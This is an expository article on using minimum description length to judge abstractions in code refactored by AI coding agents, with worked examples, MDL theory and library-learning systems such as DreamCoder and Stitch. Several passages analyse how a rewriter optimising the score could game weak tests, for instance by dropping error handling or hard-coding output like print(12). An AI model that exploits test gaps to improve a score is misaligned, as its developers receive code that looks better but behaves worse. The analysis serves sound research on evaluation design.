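# Minimum Description Length as a Measure of Abstractions in Code Written by AI Agents

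## Refactoring, abstractions and the idea of description length

The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in statistics in 1978, is a rule for choosing between rival explanations of the same data. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) defines the best explanation as the one that provides the shortest description of the data. The principle also applies to source code, which is a kind of data. A programmer can usually divide the same code into functions in many ways, and under MDL the best division is the one that gives the shortest description of all the code.

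Interest in description length as a measure of code quality has grown with the spread of code agents. A code agent is a language model that reads and edits files and runs tools over many steps with little human help. Agents now reorganise a good deal of code as well as writing it. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Refactoring*, examined 14,998 commits (saved sets of changes) that agents had made to open-source Java projects. Reorganising code was an explicit aim in 3,907 of them. One developer in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) reports spending about a fifth of working time on reorganisation and leaving all of it to agents.

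Someone then has to judge whether the result is any good. Description length is an attractive measure because a computer can calculate it without human judgment, and in a small study programmers tended to prefer the versions that scored well on it. It is much less clear that programmers' preferences still match the score when an agent wrote the code or worked to improve the score.

### Three programs and two libraries

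Suppose a shop keeps three short Python programs. The first adds up the shop's orders, the second finds its largest refund, and the third counts its staff.

```python
# orders.py
rows = [r.strip().split(",") for r in open("orders.csv") if r.strip()]
print(sum(float(r[2]) for r in rows))

# refunds.py
rows = [r.strip().split(",") for r in open("refunds.csv") if r.strip()]
print(max(float(r[1]) for r in rows))

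# staff.py
rows = [r.strip().split(",") for r in open("staff.csv") if r.strip()]
print(len(rows))
```

Each program opens with the same block, which reads a file, skips blank lines and splits the rest at the commas. A programmer who wants to move that block into a shared file could write a general function:

```python
def read_rows(path):
    return [r.strip().split(",") for r in open(path) if r.strip()]
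```

All three programs can call it, so `staff.py` shrinks to `print(len(read_rows("staff.csv")))`. Or the programmer could write a narrow one:

```python
def order_total():
    rows = [r.strip().split(",") for r in open("orders.csv") if r.strip()]
    return sum(float(r[2]) for r in rows)
```

`orders.py` now contains only `print(order_total())`. But the function hard-codes the file name, the column and the addition, so the other two programs can't reuse it and still contain their own copies of the block.

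Both rewrites are refactorings. Martin Fowler's *Definition Of Refactoring* (2004) gives the standard meaning, which is a change to the internal structure of software that makes it "easier to understand and cheaper to modify" without changing its observable behaviour. `read_rows` and `order_total` are abstractions, or named and reusable pieces of code, though `order_total` is reusable only in a limited sense. A library is the set of abstractions that a group of programs shares, and a factorisation is one way of dividing the code into a library and the programs that call it. The shop has two factorisations to choose from and could invent more. Kovačič, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design*, describe the aim as a level of abstraction that is "neither too specific nor too general". By that standard `order_total` is too specific, and a single function with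 a dozen options for separators, columns and kinds of sum would be too general.

### Why passing tests cannot settle the choice

Programmers normally check a refactoring by running tests, which feed a program known inputs and compare its output with the expected one. Studies of automatic refactoring use these tests as a gate, accepting a rewrite only if it still passes the tests that the original passed. Kovačič and colleagues, whose system Librarian moves repeated code from many programs into a shared library, at first required each rewritten program to pass at least as large a share of its tests as before. The later version of *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* is stricter and requires the rewritten program to pass every test that the original passed. If a rewrite fixes one failing test and breaks another, the share stays the same, so the rewrite passes the older gate but fails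 the newer one.

Even the strict gate catches only the errors that the tests trigger. If no test uses a file with a blank line, a version of `read_rows` without the blank-line check would pass every test and then crash on a real file of orders that contains one. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models*, a survey of 87 research and supporting records, note that passing tests does not show that two programs behave alike. They add that refactoring needs a structural objective as well as preserved behaviour.

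Tests don't help with that second half, however many there are. The general factorisation, the narrow one and the original code all print the same three numbers, so even doing nothing passes the tests. The difference between the two factorisations appears only when somebody has to change the code. If the shop's supplier switches from commas to semicolons in all three files, the general version needs one edit and the narrow version needs three.

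Parnas (1972) made this argument long before language models. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* divides a small indexing program, which lists every rotation of every line of a text in alphabetical order, in two ways. The first gives each processing step (input, rotation, sorting and output) its own module. The second gives each module a design decision to hide, such as how the computer stores the lines. "Both schemes will work," Parnas wrote, and the two systems might even be identical once assembled into runnable form. But a decision to stop holding all the lines in memory would require changes to every module in the first version and only one in the second. People use other forms of the program to change and understand it, but tests use only the runnable form, so they cannot detect this difference.

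Recent benchmarks for agents have had to deal with this. *SWE Atlas* (2026) grades each refactoring task with an average of 18 tests and 17.4 other criteria, including maintainability and the removal of leftover code. A solution has to pass the tests and satisfy all the mandatory criteria. *CodeTaste* (2026) compares agents' refactorings with large ones that human developers made in popular projects. Agents reached up to 70% alignment with the humans when the instructions specified the refactoring in detail, but under 8% when they had to work out for themselves what to change. Those figures date from March 2026 and agents have improved since, but a measure of factorisations would have to help close this gap between carrying out a design and choosing one.

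A human or machine has to judge every case against written criteria. A measure that a program can compute from the code alone would take less work, and description length is one candidate.

### Description length, worked in bits

Description length is based on a link between probability and message length. If a sender and a receiver agree beforehand on how likely each possible message is, the sender can give likely messages short codes and unlikely ones long codes. The ideal code length for a message of probability *p* is −log₂ *p* bits, so a message with probability 1/2 takes one bit and one with probability 1/1024 takes ten.

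A language model supplies exactly the probabilities this needs. It reads text as a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words or symbols) and gives a probability to each possible next token in view of the tokens before it. The description length of a text is therefore a sum over its tokens:

$$L(t_1 t_2 \dots t_n) = \log_2 \frac{1}{p(t_1)} + \log_2 \frac{1}{p(t_2 \mid t_1)} + \dots + \log_2 \frac{1}{p(t_n \mid t_1 \dots t_{n-1})}$$

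The three tokens `for r in` from the shop's code can serve as an example, with invented probabilities. The model gives `for` a probability of 1/4 at that point, then `r` 1/8, since a programmer might have picked many other names, and then `in` 1/2. The tokens take 2, 3 and 1 bits, so the description length is 6 bits. Multiplying the probabilities gives the same answer, because 1/4 × 1/8 × 1/2 is 1/64 and −log₂(1/64) is 6. A real model would give `in` a probability close to 1 after `for r`, so that token would add almost nothing to the description length. Some papers use natural logarithms and count in nats; 6 bits are about 4.16 nats.

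A method called arithmetic coding can use these probabilities to produce a compressed file of about this many bits. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it into pieces whose widths are the probabilities of the possible first tokens. It keeps the piece for the token that occurred, divides that piece in the same way for the second token, and repeats this for each later token. After `for r in`, the remaining interval has width 1/64, and it takes roughly six binary digits to identify it. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure and shows that its output is almost as short as the ideal. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) uses the same calculation for the compressed length of text.

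This description is complete only if the receiver also has the model. Delétang and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its original size, but to about 1,409% when they counted the model. Work on code leaves the model out, which is reasonable when comparing the lengths of two factorisations because the model would add the same amount to both. Every description length is still relative to a scoring model, the language model whose probabilities are used to calculate it. Kovačič and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a fairly small open model, as a compromise between quality, speed and cost.

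Description length depends on how predictable the code is to the model, as well as how long it is. If a programmer renames `r` to something that the model gives a probability of 1/1024, the code still has three tokens, but its description length rises from 6 bits to 13. Kovačič and colleagues chose description length over a plain token count partly for this reason. They point to Perl golf, where players write the shortest Perl program they can for a task and the winning entries are famously unreadable. Description length should favor such programs at least somewhat less than a token count does, because it also increases when code is unusual.

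The description length of a whole factorisation is the description length of the library plus that of each rewritten program given the library. An abstraction lowers this two-part sum only if it shortens the programs by more than it lengthens the library. The description-length ratio, which papers usually call the "MDL ratio", is the total after refactoring divided by the total before. A ratio below 1 means that the refactoring compressed the code.

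Two related quantities turn up constantly in the experiments. Surprise per token is the description length divided by the number of tokens, here 6/3 = 2 bits. Perplexity is 2 raised to that power, here 4, and it means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were picking among four equally likely tokens. (With nats, the base is *e* and the perplexity comes out the same.)

Total description length and average surprise per token are easily confused, but they can move in opposite directions. If two more tokens, each with a probability of 1/2, are added to the example, the description length rises from 6 bits to 8, while surprise per token falls from 2 bits to 1.6 and perplexity from 4 to about 3. Predictable padding therefore makes code longer to describe but lowers its average surprise per token. Kovačič and colleagues call their objective "perplexity" in places, although its formula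 is a total.

Perplexity also depends on how it is calculated. Different models split text into tokens differently, so their perplexities are not directly comparable. Even with one model, the amount of context matters. In an example from Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, GPT-2 gets a perplexity of 19.44 on a test text when it reads separate blocks of 1,024 tokens, and 16.44 when the blocks overlap by half. A difference of that size could easily be larger than the difference between two refactorings, so a fair comparison has to calculate perplexity the same way for both.

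### Two older metrics

Experiments often compare description length with two measures that software engineers have used for decades. Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a piece of code, which equals the number of decisions, such as `if` statements and loops, plus one. The maintainability index combines cyclomatic complexity, the number of lines and Halstead volume (a measure of size based on counts of operators and operands) into a single score. A higher score means the code should be easier to maintain.

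*Introduction to Code Metrics*, the manual for the Radon tool, gives the original Maintainability Index as 171 − 5.2 ln *V* − 0.23 *G* − 16.2 ln *L*, where *V* is the volume, *G* the complexity and *L* the number of lines. The constants come from a regression. As van Deursen recounts in *Think Twice Before Using the "Maintainability Index"* (2014), Paul Oman and Jack Hagemeister asked engineers to rate some Hewlett-Packard systems from 1 to 100, computed 40 metrics for each system and fitted the combination that best matched the ratings. His main objection is that all the metrics in the index rise with size, so a count of lines would measure much the same thing.

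The formulas are also difficult to use for judging abstractions because neither has a term for repetition between files. The original index averages its inputs over modules, so three near-identical files score about as well as one.

### Author, selection pressure and reader

Whether description length is a good measure for agents' code is really three questions, because an agent can enter at three different points.

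The scoring model is a language model, so it might give high probabilities to code written by an agent because the phrasing is typical of language models, whatever the quality of the abstractions. Kovačič and colleagues' original benchmark, MiniCode, mixes human and model authors. Humans wrote its 300 competition solutions, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote its 262 small repositories, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote its 20 large ones, which average 6,433 lines. The same surprise per token may not indicate the same quality of abstraction in all three groups.

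Selection pressure, meaning how hard a system searches for code with a good score, is a separate matter. Best-of-K selection, in which a system samples K candidates and keeps the best, applies relatively little. Librarian typically samples eight refactorings and keeps the one with the shortest description length among those that pass the test gate. An agent that can see its score while it works applies more pressure. *From Cosmetic to Structural* (Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg, 2026) sets up such a loop with a different metric. The agent asks a tool for a list of structural faults, edits the file and asks again, with instructions to continue until the tool reports none. Kovačič and colleagues suggest training agents with compression as the reward, which would apply still more pressure. A harder search is more likely to find code that scores well for a bad reason, so a measure that works for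 ranking eight sampled refactorings may fail as a training target.

"Easier to understand" in Fowler's definition meant easier for a person, but an agent may well be the next to change the code. Some of the same qualities in code seem to help both. Hagatulah and colleagues cite an earlier study by Borg and colleagues in which language models broke Python files less often while refactoring them if the files already scored well on a measure of code health designed for human maintainers. But agents also have their own habits. Kovačič and colleagues observed Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write a shared library, import it in the right place and then write the same functions again instead of calling them.

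## What the theory says about which factorisation is better

Rissanen (1978), in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, fitted models to time series, which are sequences of measurements such as daily temperatures. The number of digits needed to write down a series depends on the model assumed to have produced it, so he chose the model that made this number smallest. This determined both how many parameters the model had and what their values were. A programmer who divides code into functions similarly has to decide how many functions to write and what to put in them.

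### The two-part code

The 1978 method writes the data down in two parts. The first describes a hypothesis *H* and the second describes the data *D* with the help of *H*. The best hypothesis is the one with the smallest sum

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H)$$

Grünwald (2007) illustrates this in *The Minimum Description Length Principle* by fitting curves to points on a graph. A straight line takes few bits to describe, but it misses most of the points, so the description must also list the errors. A polynomial of high enough degree passes through every point, but its coefficients take many bits. The curve with the shortest total description is usually of intermediate complexity, and such curves also predict new points from the same source much better.

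For code, *H* is the library and *D* is the set of programs. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, a paper on what learners with limited computing power can extract from data, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note that *H* can store a repeating pattern once, so the description of the data doesn't have to repeat it. The two extremes from the graph have counterparts in code. One is an empty library, which leaves every copy of every block in the programs. The other is a library with one complete function per program, like the shop's `order_total`, which shrinks each program to a line but makes the library as long as the programs used to be.

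The second term has an obvious definition, −log *P*(*D* | *H*), but the first is harder to define. Grünwald points out that the same hypothesis can be long in one encoding and short in another, so the procedure risks becoming arbitrary without a principle for choosing the encoding.

Choosing an encoding for libraries amounts to choosing a prior probability for each of them. By a result called the Kraft inequality, the code lengths *l* of any unambiguous encoding satisfy Σ 2^(−*l*) ≤ 1, so one can read 2^(−*l*) as a probability. Vitányi and Li, in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, derive the two-part sum from Bayes's rule in this way. They take the negative logarithm of both sides:

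$$-\log \Pr(H \mid D) = -\log \Pr(D \mid H) - \log P(H) + \log \Pr(D)$$

The last term is the same for every hypothesis, so minimising the other two selects the hypothesis with the highest probability given the data, called the maximum a posteriori choice. A library that is ten bits longer than another has a prior probability 1,024 times smaller, so it is selected over the shorter one only if it makes the programs more than 1,024 times as probable.

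The weights this prior puts on hypotheses can be read as what Grünwald and Roos call a "luckiness function". A large weight on a simple hypothesis may express only the hope that it will do well on a small sample, and a statistician can choose the weights for purely practical reasons. A programmer's preference for a small library seems closer to this than to a belief that one library is the true one.

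### One-part codes

Grünwald calls the two-part code "crude" when its encoding of *H* is ad hoc. The two-part code is also slightly wasteful, because many hypotheses can describe the same data and the code reserves a description for each combination but only ever uses the shortest. Refined versions of MDL often use other codes that are never longer and sometimes shorter.

One of them, normalised maximum likelihood, starts from the probability that each possible data set gets from its own best-fitting hypothesis. These probabilities add up to more than 1, so the method divides each by their sum:

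$$p_{\text{NML}}(D) = \frac{\max_H P(D \mid H)}{\sum_{D'} \max_H P(D' \mid H)}$$

Suppose a coin with unknown bias is tossed twice. The best fit for two heads is a coin that always lands heads, which gives that result a probability of 1. A coin that always lands tails does the same for two tails. For heads then tails, or tails then heads, the best fit is a fair coin, which gives each result a probability of 1/4. These four probabilities sum to 2.5, and dividing each by the sum gives 0.4 each for two heads and two tails, and 0.1 for each mixed result. The logarithm of the sum, here about 1.3 bits, measures how flexible the whole set of hypotheses is. A set that can fit almost anything has a large sum, which adds to the code length of every data set.

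A prequential code instead predicts each item from the items before it, then refits the model. Grünwald and Roos give a suitable rule for the coin, which estimates the probability of heads as (h + 1/2)/(n + 1) after h heads in n tosses. The first head gets probability 1/2 and the second gets 3/4, so the pair gets 0.375, close to the 0.4 above. The sender never has to describe a hypothesis, because the receiver can refit the same model. A language model does something similar when it reads a file. Its weights stay fixed, but it can easily predict a block that it has already read.

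Grünwald recommends refined, one-part codes wherever there is a choice. They are less helpful to a programmer who wants a library, because they measure how well a whole family of hypotheses fits the data without having to pick one. Work on refactoring still uses the two-part sum.

### When extraction pays

The sum is easiest to work out if every token costs the same. Suppose a block of *b* tokens appears in *n* places. Left alone, the copies take *nb* tokens. Extracting the block into a function means writing it once, adding an overhead of *d* tokens for the definition (the `def` line, the name, the `return`) and putting a call of *c* tokens in each of the *n* places. Extraction is shorter when *nb* is greater than *b* + *d* + *nc*, or

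$$(n-1)\,b > d + nc$$

With *d* = 8 and *c* = 6, the results for blocks of different lengths are as follows.

| Tokens in the block | Uses needed | Tokens if copied | Tokens if extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 80 | 60 |
| 20 | 3 | 60 | 46 |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 48 |
| 7 | 16 | 112 | 111 |
| 6 | never | – | – |

A folk rule among programmers is to extract a block the third time it appears. The inequality gives the same threshold for blocks of 14 to 20 tokens. The threshold is lower for longer blocks and higher for shorter ones, and a block no longer than its own call is never worth extracting.

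A large saving is also evidence that the repetition is not a coincidence. Grünwald shows that if fair coin tosses produced the data, the probability that an encoding fixed in advance shortens them by more than *k* bits is at most 2^(−*k*). The result extends to other distributions. If two programs were independent draws from the scoring model and each token took one bit to encode, the chance of saving 20 bits by extracting a shared block, as in the first row of the table, would be at most about one in a million. So the two programs almost certainly have something in common. The saving doesn't show whether they will still have it in common after one of them is next changed.

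### Near-duplicates and the wrong abstraction

Real copies usually differ a little. The shop's three programs read different files, so `read_rows` takes the file name as a parameter. If each parameter adds two tokens to the definition and two to every call, the 20 tokens saved on two uses of a 40-token block will cover three parameters (18 tokens) but not four (24). With ten uses, the saving is 292 tokens and each parameter adds 22, so the inequality would hold even for a function with thirteen parameters, which few programmers would want to call.

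Sometimes one caller needs a step that the others don't. The function then needs a flag, which is a parameter that switches the step on, and an `if` statement to test it. Say this takes 12 tokens per variant: four in the definition, four for the test and four in the call. The step itself takes the same number of tokens wherever it goes, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Serving a new caller through the existing function takes 6 + 12 = 18 tokens, while pasting a copy of a 40-token block takes 40. Adding a flag therefore takes fewer tokens, both for this caller and for the next one that needs a special step.

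Metz's post *the wrong abstraction*, which grew out of a 2014 talk to users of the Ruby on Rails web framework, describes a sequence of decisions that many programmers have come to regret. One programmer notices duplication, extracts it and gives it a name. Later a requirement arrives that the abstraction almost fits, and a second programmer, who feels bound to keep it, adds a parameter and a conditional. More requirements lead to more parameters and conditionals until nobody can follow the code. By then people are reluctant to throw it away because of the effort already put into it. Metz concludes that "duplication is far cheaper than the wrong abstraction", and recommends pasting the function's body back into every caller, deleting whatever that caller doesn't use, and only then looking for new abstractions.

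The inequality is partly consistent with Metz's view. If the callers share a core of *s* tokens and each also needs a flag, extraction shortens the code when (*n* − 1)*s* exceeds 8 + 18*n*. Once the shared core has shrunk to 18 tokens or fewer, pasting the function back into its callers makes the code shorter, however many callers there are. This fits Metz's observation that callers of a bad abstraction were often running fairly different code.

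They disagree when the core stays large. Once there are three callers, sharing a 40-token core saves enough tokens to justify a flag for every caller, and the saving grows with each further caller. Ten independent flags give a function 1,024 possible combinations of settings, but the tenth flag adds no more tokens than the first. The token count doesn't include the difficulty of understanding how the flags interact. A scoring model might assign such a function a lower probability, and therefore a longer description, but the theory doesn't guarantee that.

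Metz's story also violates an assumption behind MDL. Grünwald says the preference for simple hypotheses is justified only if future data come from roughly the same source as past data, and a new requirement often changes the source. An abstraction that compresses existing programs may then compress later ones very little, which is why some researchers measure compression on later tasks instead.

Other programmers think the slogan has done some harm. Code with Jason's *Why I don't buy "duplication is cheaper than the wrong abstraction"* raises the concern that it leads developers to poor decisions. Joel Drapper replies that Metz never argued against making the abstraction in the first place. He thinks an abstraction that fits present needs is as right as it can be, since nobody can tell what the future will require. Minimising the two-part sum leads to similar advice, provided somebody recalculates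 it after each change and is willing to undo an extraction that no longer reduces the sum. A system that only adds functions to its library would repeat the mistake in Metz's story.

### How refactoring departs from textbook MDL

In textbook MDL the data are fixed, and Grünwald requires that a receiver be able to reconstruct them exactly from the description. Refactoring doesn't meet this requirement, because nobody can recover the original variable names, comments or unused branches from the rewritten programs, and usually nobody wants to. The new version only has to preserve the behaviour that the tests check.

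The objective in *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* is therefore unusual in that it equals the two-part sum if the code passes the tests and infinity if it doesn't. In Bayesian terms, both parts of the sum belong to the prior, since both measure the probability that the scoring model assigns to code. The tests serve as the data. Code that passes has a likelihood of 1, which adds −log 1 = 0 to the sum, and code that fails has a likelihood of 0, which adds infinity, so the method picks the most probable code that passes.

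This removes a safeguard against oversimplification. When a polynomial is too simple, its errors grow and *L*(*D* | *H*) rises to penalise it, but a refactoring that is too simple incurs no penalty until a test fails. Deleting the blank-line check from `read_rows` would count as an improvement if the tests missed it. If the only test of `staff.py` uses a file that lists twelve people, the program `print(12)` passes it and is shorter than any program that reads the file.

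The prior matters more when the tests cover less. In the competition part of MiniCode, a solution averages 87 lines and has about ten tests. Ten tests can't fully specify what 87 lines of code should do, so a good deal depends on the rewriting model not exploiting gaps in the tests.

A score may fall because the rewriter found a shared abstraction, dropped some error handling, deleted comments, or replaced unusual names with common ones. Some of these changes are improvements, but only the first concerns factorisation. The extraction inequality isolates its effect by assuming that everything else stays the same.

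### Why an ideal compressor is nearly indifferent

Using the best possible encoding would avoid an arbitrary choice, and the usual candidate is Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity *K*(*x*) of a text *x* is the length of the shortest computer program that prints *x* and then halts. It depends only to a limited extent on the programming language. Grünwald and Vitányi (2004) explain why in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, using Java and LISP as examples. A compiler written in LISP can translate Java into LISP, and attaching it to any Java program gives a LISP program that prints the same text. The shortest LISP program for any text is therefore longer than the shortest Java program by at most a fixed amount, which depends on the compiler and not on the text. The same argument works in the other direction, and the result is called the invariance theorem.

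Kolmogorov complexity turns out to be almost useless for choosing between duplicated and factored code. Call the duplicated version *x* and the factored version *y*. A short tool called an inliner can turn *y* into *x* by replacing each call with the body of the function. Finzi and colleagues state the general rule that running a program *f* on a text can add no more information than *f* itself contains:

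$$K(f(x)) \le K(x) + K(f) + c$$

where *c* is a constant. Applied to the inliner, this means that *K*(*x*) is at most *K*(*y*) plus the length of the inliner and a constant. A second tool can turn *x* into *y* by finding the repeated block and putting calls in its place, so *K*(*y*) is at most *K*(*x*) plus the length of that tool and a constant. Neither tool gets longer as the number of copies grows. With 10,000 copies of a 40-token block, the token count falls from 400,000 to 60,048 after extraction, but the Kolmogorov complexity hardly moves.

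*Information Distance* (2010) gives a rule that leads to the same conclusion. The information in a pair of texts is roughly the information in one of them plus the information needed to reconstruct the other from it. Either version of the code is easy to reconstruct from the other, so both contain about the same information.

The small difference that remains tends to favour the unfactored code. One inliner works for every function in the codebase, but the extracting tool must be given each function's name and the start and end of each block. The name `read_rows` appears nowhere in the shop's original programs, so it is new information. But ideal compression favours refactoring when the copies differ for no good reason. If one copy names its variable `r` and another names it `row`, merging them into one function discards that difference, and no inliner can restore it.

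By the invariance theorem, switching to another general-purpose language can shift the comparison by at most a constant, perhaps the length of a compiler, so it can't produce a preference for factoring that keeps growing with the number of copies. A compiler is also far longer than the 20-token difference in the first row of the table, so the constant could outweigh that difference. No program can compute *K* for every text.

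Even if someone could compute the total, it wouldn't determine where the library should end and the programs begin. Vitányi and Li observe that there are generally many ways to divide data into meaningful information and remaining detail. In a painting, the meaningful information might be the scene, the brush strokes or something finer, depending on what interests the viewer. Their ideal version of MDL breaks ties by choosing the simplest hypothesis, which for code would mean the simplest library. This rule is a convention with no particular connection to what makes a library good to work with.

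### Encodings that miss repetition

So a strong preference for factoring has to come from an encoding that falls short of the ideal, as all practical encodings do. Grünwald explains that practical MDL deliberately uses description methods weaker than a general-purpose programming language so that one can calculate the shortest description. As a result, some regular data will look irregular. Counting tokens is an extreme case, since it counts every copy in full unless the programmer has moved the repeated code into a function.

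Limits on computing time have a similar effect. A good pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a small seed into a long string of random-looking digits. Finzi and colleagues show that its output is almost incompressible for any observer limited to a feasible amount of computation. If a program contains a pasted table of 1,000 such digits, replacing the table with the generator and its seed would greatly shorten the program's description under a language model, which can't work out the rule from the digits, but would barely change its length under an ideal compressor.

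For ordinary copied blocks, the result depends on what the encoding can use as context. Software Heritage, an archive of publicly available source code, compresses each file separately, which misses repetition between files, as Nardone and Ferragina (2026) note in *LLM-based Source Code Compression via Thresholded Symbol Ranking*. Standard compressors also look for exact matches, whereas a language model can use approximate ones, so renaming a variable affects its compression less. Nardone and Ferragina used language models to compress one file at a time and achieved up to 82% better compression than standard tools that also worked on individual files. The advantage was at most 68% over standard tools applied to an archive whose files had been reordered so that the tools could exploit repetition between them.

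The choice of context can change whether extracting duplicated code shortens the description. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new token takes 1 nat to encode, and a token in a second copy takes 0.05 nats if the first copy is in the same context. Two copies of the 40-token block then take 40 + 2 = 42 nats, while the 60-token extracted version takes 60. Duplication therefore gives the shorter description, even though extraction gives the lower token count (60 against 80).

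The second call repeats the first, so it should arguably get the same discount, but that only brings the extracted version down to 54.3 nats. With the discount on all repeated calls, extraction starts to shorten the description at ten uses, compared with two under the token count. These numbers depend on the invented discount, but any model that copies well from its context will raise the threshold.

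Kovačič and colleagues avoid this reversal by placing the library, but not the other programs, before each program in the scoring model's context. A block that appears in two programs therefore adds its full description length to both, and moving it to the library shortens the total by the amount the inequality predicts. If they scored all the programs as one long text, much of the saving from sharing code might disappear.

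Arguably, a measure should count every copy of repeated code in full, because a maintainer has to edit each one, however predictable the later copies were. An encoding that ignores repetition between programs counts each copy separately, so it reflects the editing work more closely than an ideal compressor does. This argument is based on maintenance, not information theory.

This arrangement still penalises two kinds of copying too lightly. Copies within a single program share a context, so they add little to the score. The library is also in the context of every program, so copies of its functions add little too. With the same invented figures, a 40-token library function takes 2 nats to encode when a program pastes it in, while a call to it takes up to 6. The score might therefore penalise an agent very little for writing a shared library and then repeating its functions in each program,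 as Claude Code did in Kovačič and colleagues' experiments.

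## Library-learning systems that compress small programs

Researchers have tested the two-part sum most directly in small formal languages, where a program is a tree of symbols and its description length is little more than a count of them. Their library-learning systems collect programs, move the shared parts into functions and use those functions to write more programs. A good library should also help with problems that weren't used to build it, so researchers can test whether the library with the shortest total description does.

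### DreamCoder

*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a system of the same name that learns to solve problems by writing programs. In one experiment, it started with basic list-handling functions and 109 training problems, each consisting of 15 input-output pairs. The system works through its problems in a repeating cycle of three phases.

During the "wake" phase, the system searches for a program that solves each problem. A neural network predicts from the examples which functions the solution is likely to contain. The system then tries whole programs, from most to least probable.

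The "abstraction" phase compresses the solutions. It looks for the library *L* that minimises

$$-\log P(L) + \sum_x \min_{\rho}\,[-\log P(\rho \mid L)]$$

where *x* runs over the solved problems and *ρ* over rewritten versions of the solution to each. This is the two-part sum again. DreamCoder only rewrites programs in ways that can't change their meaning, so it needs no test gate at this point, and a cheat like `print(12)` isn't available to it.

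In the "dreaming" phase, the system assembles random programs from the new library, runs them to create made-up problems, solves those problems, and retrains the network on a mix of made-up and real ones.

Suppose DreamCoder has solved two problems, doubling every number in a list and subtracting 1 from every number. The two solutions can be rewritten in about 10^14 ways within the limits that Ellis and colleagues set. DreamCoder stores these versions compactly and finds that both solutions can use one function that applies some operation to each element of a list. This function is `map`, and it lets DreamCoder solve harder problems in later cycles.

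Compression speeds up this kind of search because each bit saved halves the maximum number of attempts. At most 2^*k* programs can each have a probability of 2^(−*k*) or more, so a search that tries programs from most to least probable reaches one with a description length of *k* bits within 2^*k* attempts. However, each function added to the library is another option at every step. DreamCoder's program for sorting a list takes five calls with the learned library and 32 with the basic functions alone. If there were 10 basic functions and the library added 20, a blind search would face about 10^32 combinations without the library and 30^5, or about 24 million, with it.

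On 108 text-editing problems from a 2017 competition, DreamCoder solved 3.7% before learning and 79.6% afterwards, with ten minutes for each problem. Part of this improvement comes from the network. To isolate the effect of compression, Ellis and colleagues built versions that saved each solution whole as a new function, much like the shop's `order_total`. The full system solved more unseen problems than these versions in every domain. They also found that deeper libraries, in which functions call other learned functions, correlated with more solved problems (0.79). This is weaker evidence, because both quantities rise as training goes on.

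### Stitch and the best single abstraction

DreamCoder's search through rewritten programs is slow. *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (Bowers, Olausson and colleagues, 2022) presented Stitch, which builds the abstraction directly. The paper's example has three programs, shown here without their outermost function definitions. Operators come before their arguments, so `+ 3 (* 4 2)` means 3 + 4 × 2.

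```
+ 3 (* (+ 2 4) 2)
map (λx. + 3 (* 4 (+ 3 x))) xs
* 2 (+ 3 (* x (+ 2 1)))
```

All three multiply two things and add 3. Bowers and colleagues give that pattern as the best abstraction:

```
fn0 a b = + 3 (* a b)

fn0 (+ 2 4) 2
map (λx. fn0 4 (+ 3 x)) xs
* 2 (fn0 x (+ 2 1))
```

If every number, operator, function name and use of a variable counts as one symbol, the original programs have 7, 9 and 9 symbols, or 25 in total. The rewritten programs have 5, 7 and 7, and the body of `fn0` adds 5, which makes 24, a saving of one symbol.

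A smaller function, `+ 3 a`, fits in four places instead of three and also gives a total of 24. `fn0` gives a smaller total, 22 against 23, only if the placeholders `a` and `b` in the library are not counted. With a corpus this small, the choice between "add 3" and "multiply, then add 3" depends on a detail of the encoding, which is the arbitrariness that Grünwald warned about.

Stitch searches for an abstraction by starting with an empty pattern and filling it in. The partial pattern `+ 3 ??`, where `??` is a hole, matches four places in the corpus. Filling the hole with a multiplication leaves three matches. Filling a hole can never add a match, so no completed version of a pattern can save more than the total size of the fragments the pattern matches now. For example, `+ 2 ??` matches only `+ 2 4` and `+ 2 1`, so nothing built from it can save more than six symbols. Once Stitch has found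 an abstraction that saves more than a partial pattern's upper bound, it drops that pattern and everything that could be built from it.

On DreamCoder's benchmark problems, Stitch usually compressed programs at least as well as DreamCoder and ran 1,000 to 10,000 times faster. Stitch adds one abstraction at a time and rewrites the programs after each. Each addition is therefore close to the best available at that step, but the finished library may not be close to the best possible.

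Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning*, a paper mainly about how people form abstractions, give a simpler formula for the value of a set of helpers *H* to a set of programs *P*:

$$\mathrm{CU}(H, P) = \sum_{h \in H} |h| \cdot \mathrm{occ}(h, P)$$

Here |*h*| is the size of a helper and occ(*h*, *P*) is the number of programs that use it, not counting uses inside a larger helper. A 10-symbol helper used in four programs scores 40. The score captures the trade-off between a large function that fits few programs and a small one that fits many. But it ignores the symbols needed to write the helper and to call it, so even a helper with a single use, which the extraction inequality would reject, gets a positive score.

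Hernandez Cano and colleagues also prove that finding the best single helper is NP-complete, even for programs without nested structure. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time. Stitch is still fast on the programs people have tried because its pruning happens to work well on them. For a large codebase, we shouldn't expect to find the factorisation with the smallest description length. In practice, the measure can only be used to rank candidates that another process proposes.

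### Patterns hidden by surface differences

Stitch compares programs symbol by symbol. It can't detect that `2 + 1` and `1 + 3` both add 1 to something, because the 1 is in a different position in each. *babble* (Cao, Kunkel and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with a list of equations for the language, such as *X* + *Y* = *Y* + *X*. It uses them to work out all the equivalent forms of each program and stores these in an e-graph, a structure that keeps shared parts only once. It then looks for the most specific pattern that fits two fragments in any of their forms. For this pair the pattern is *X* + 1.

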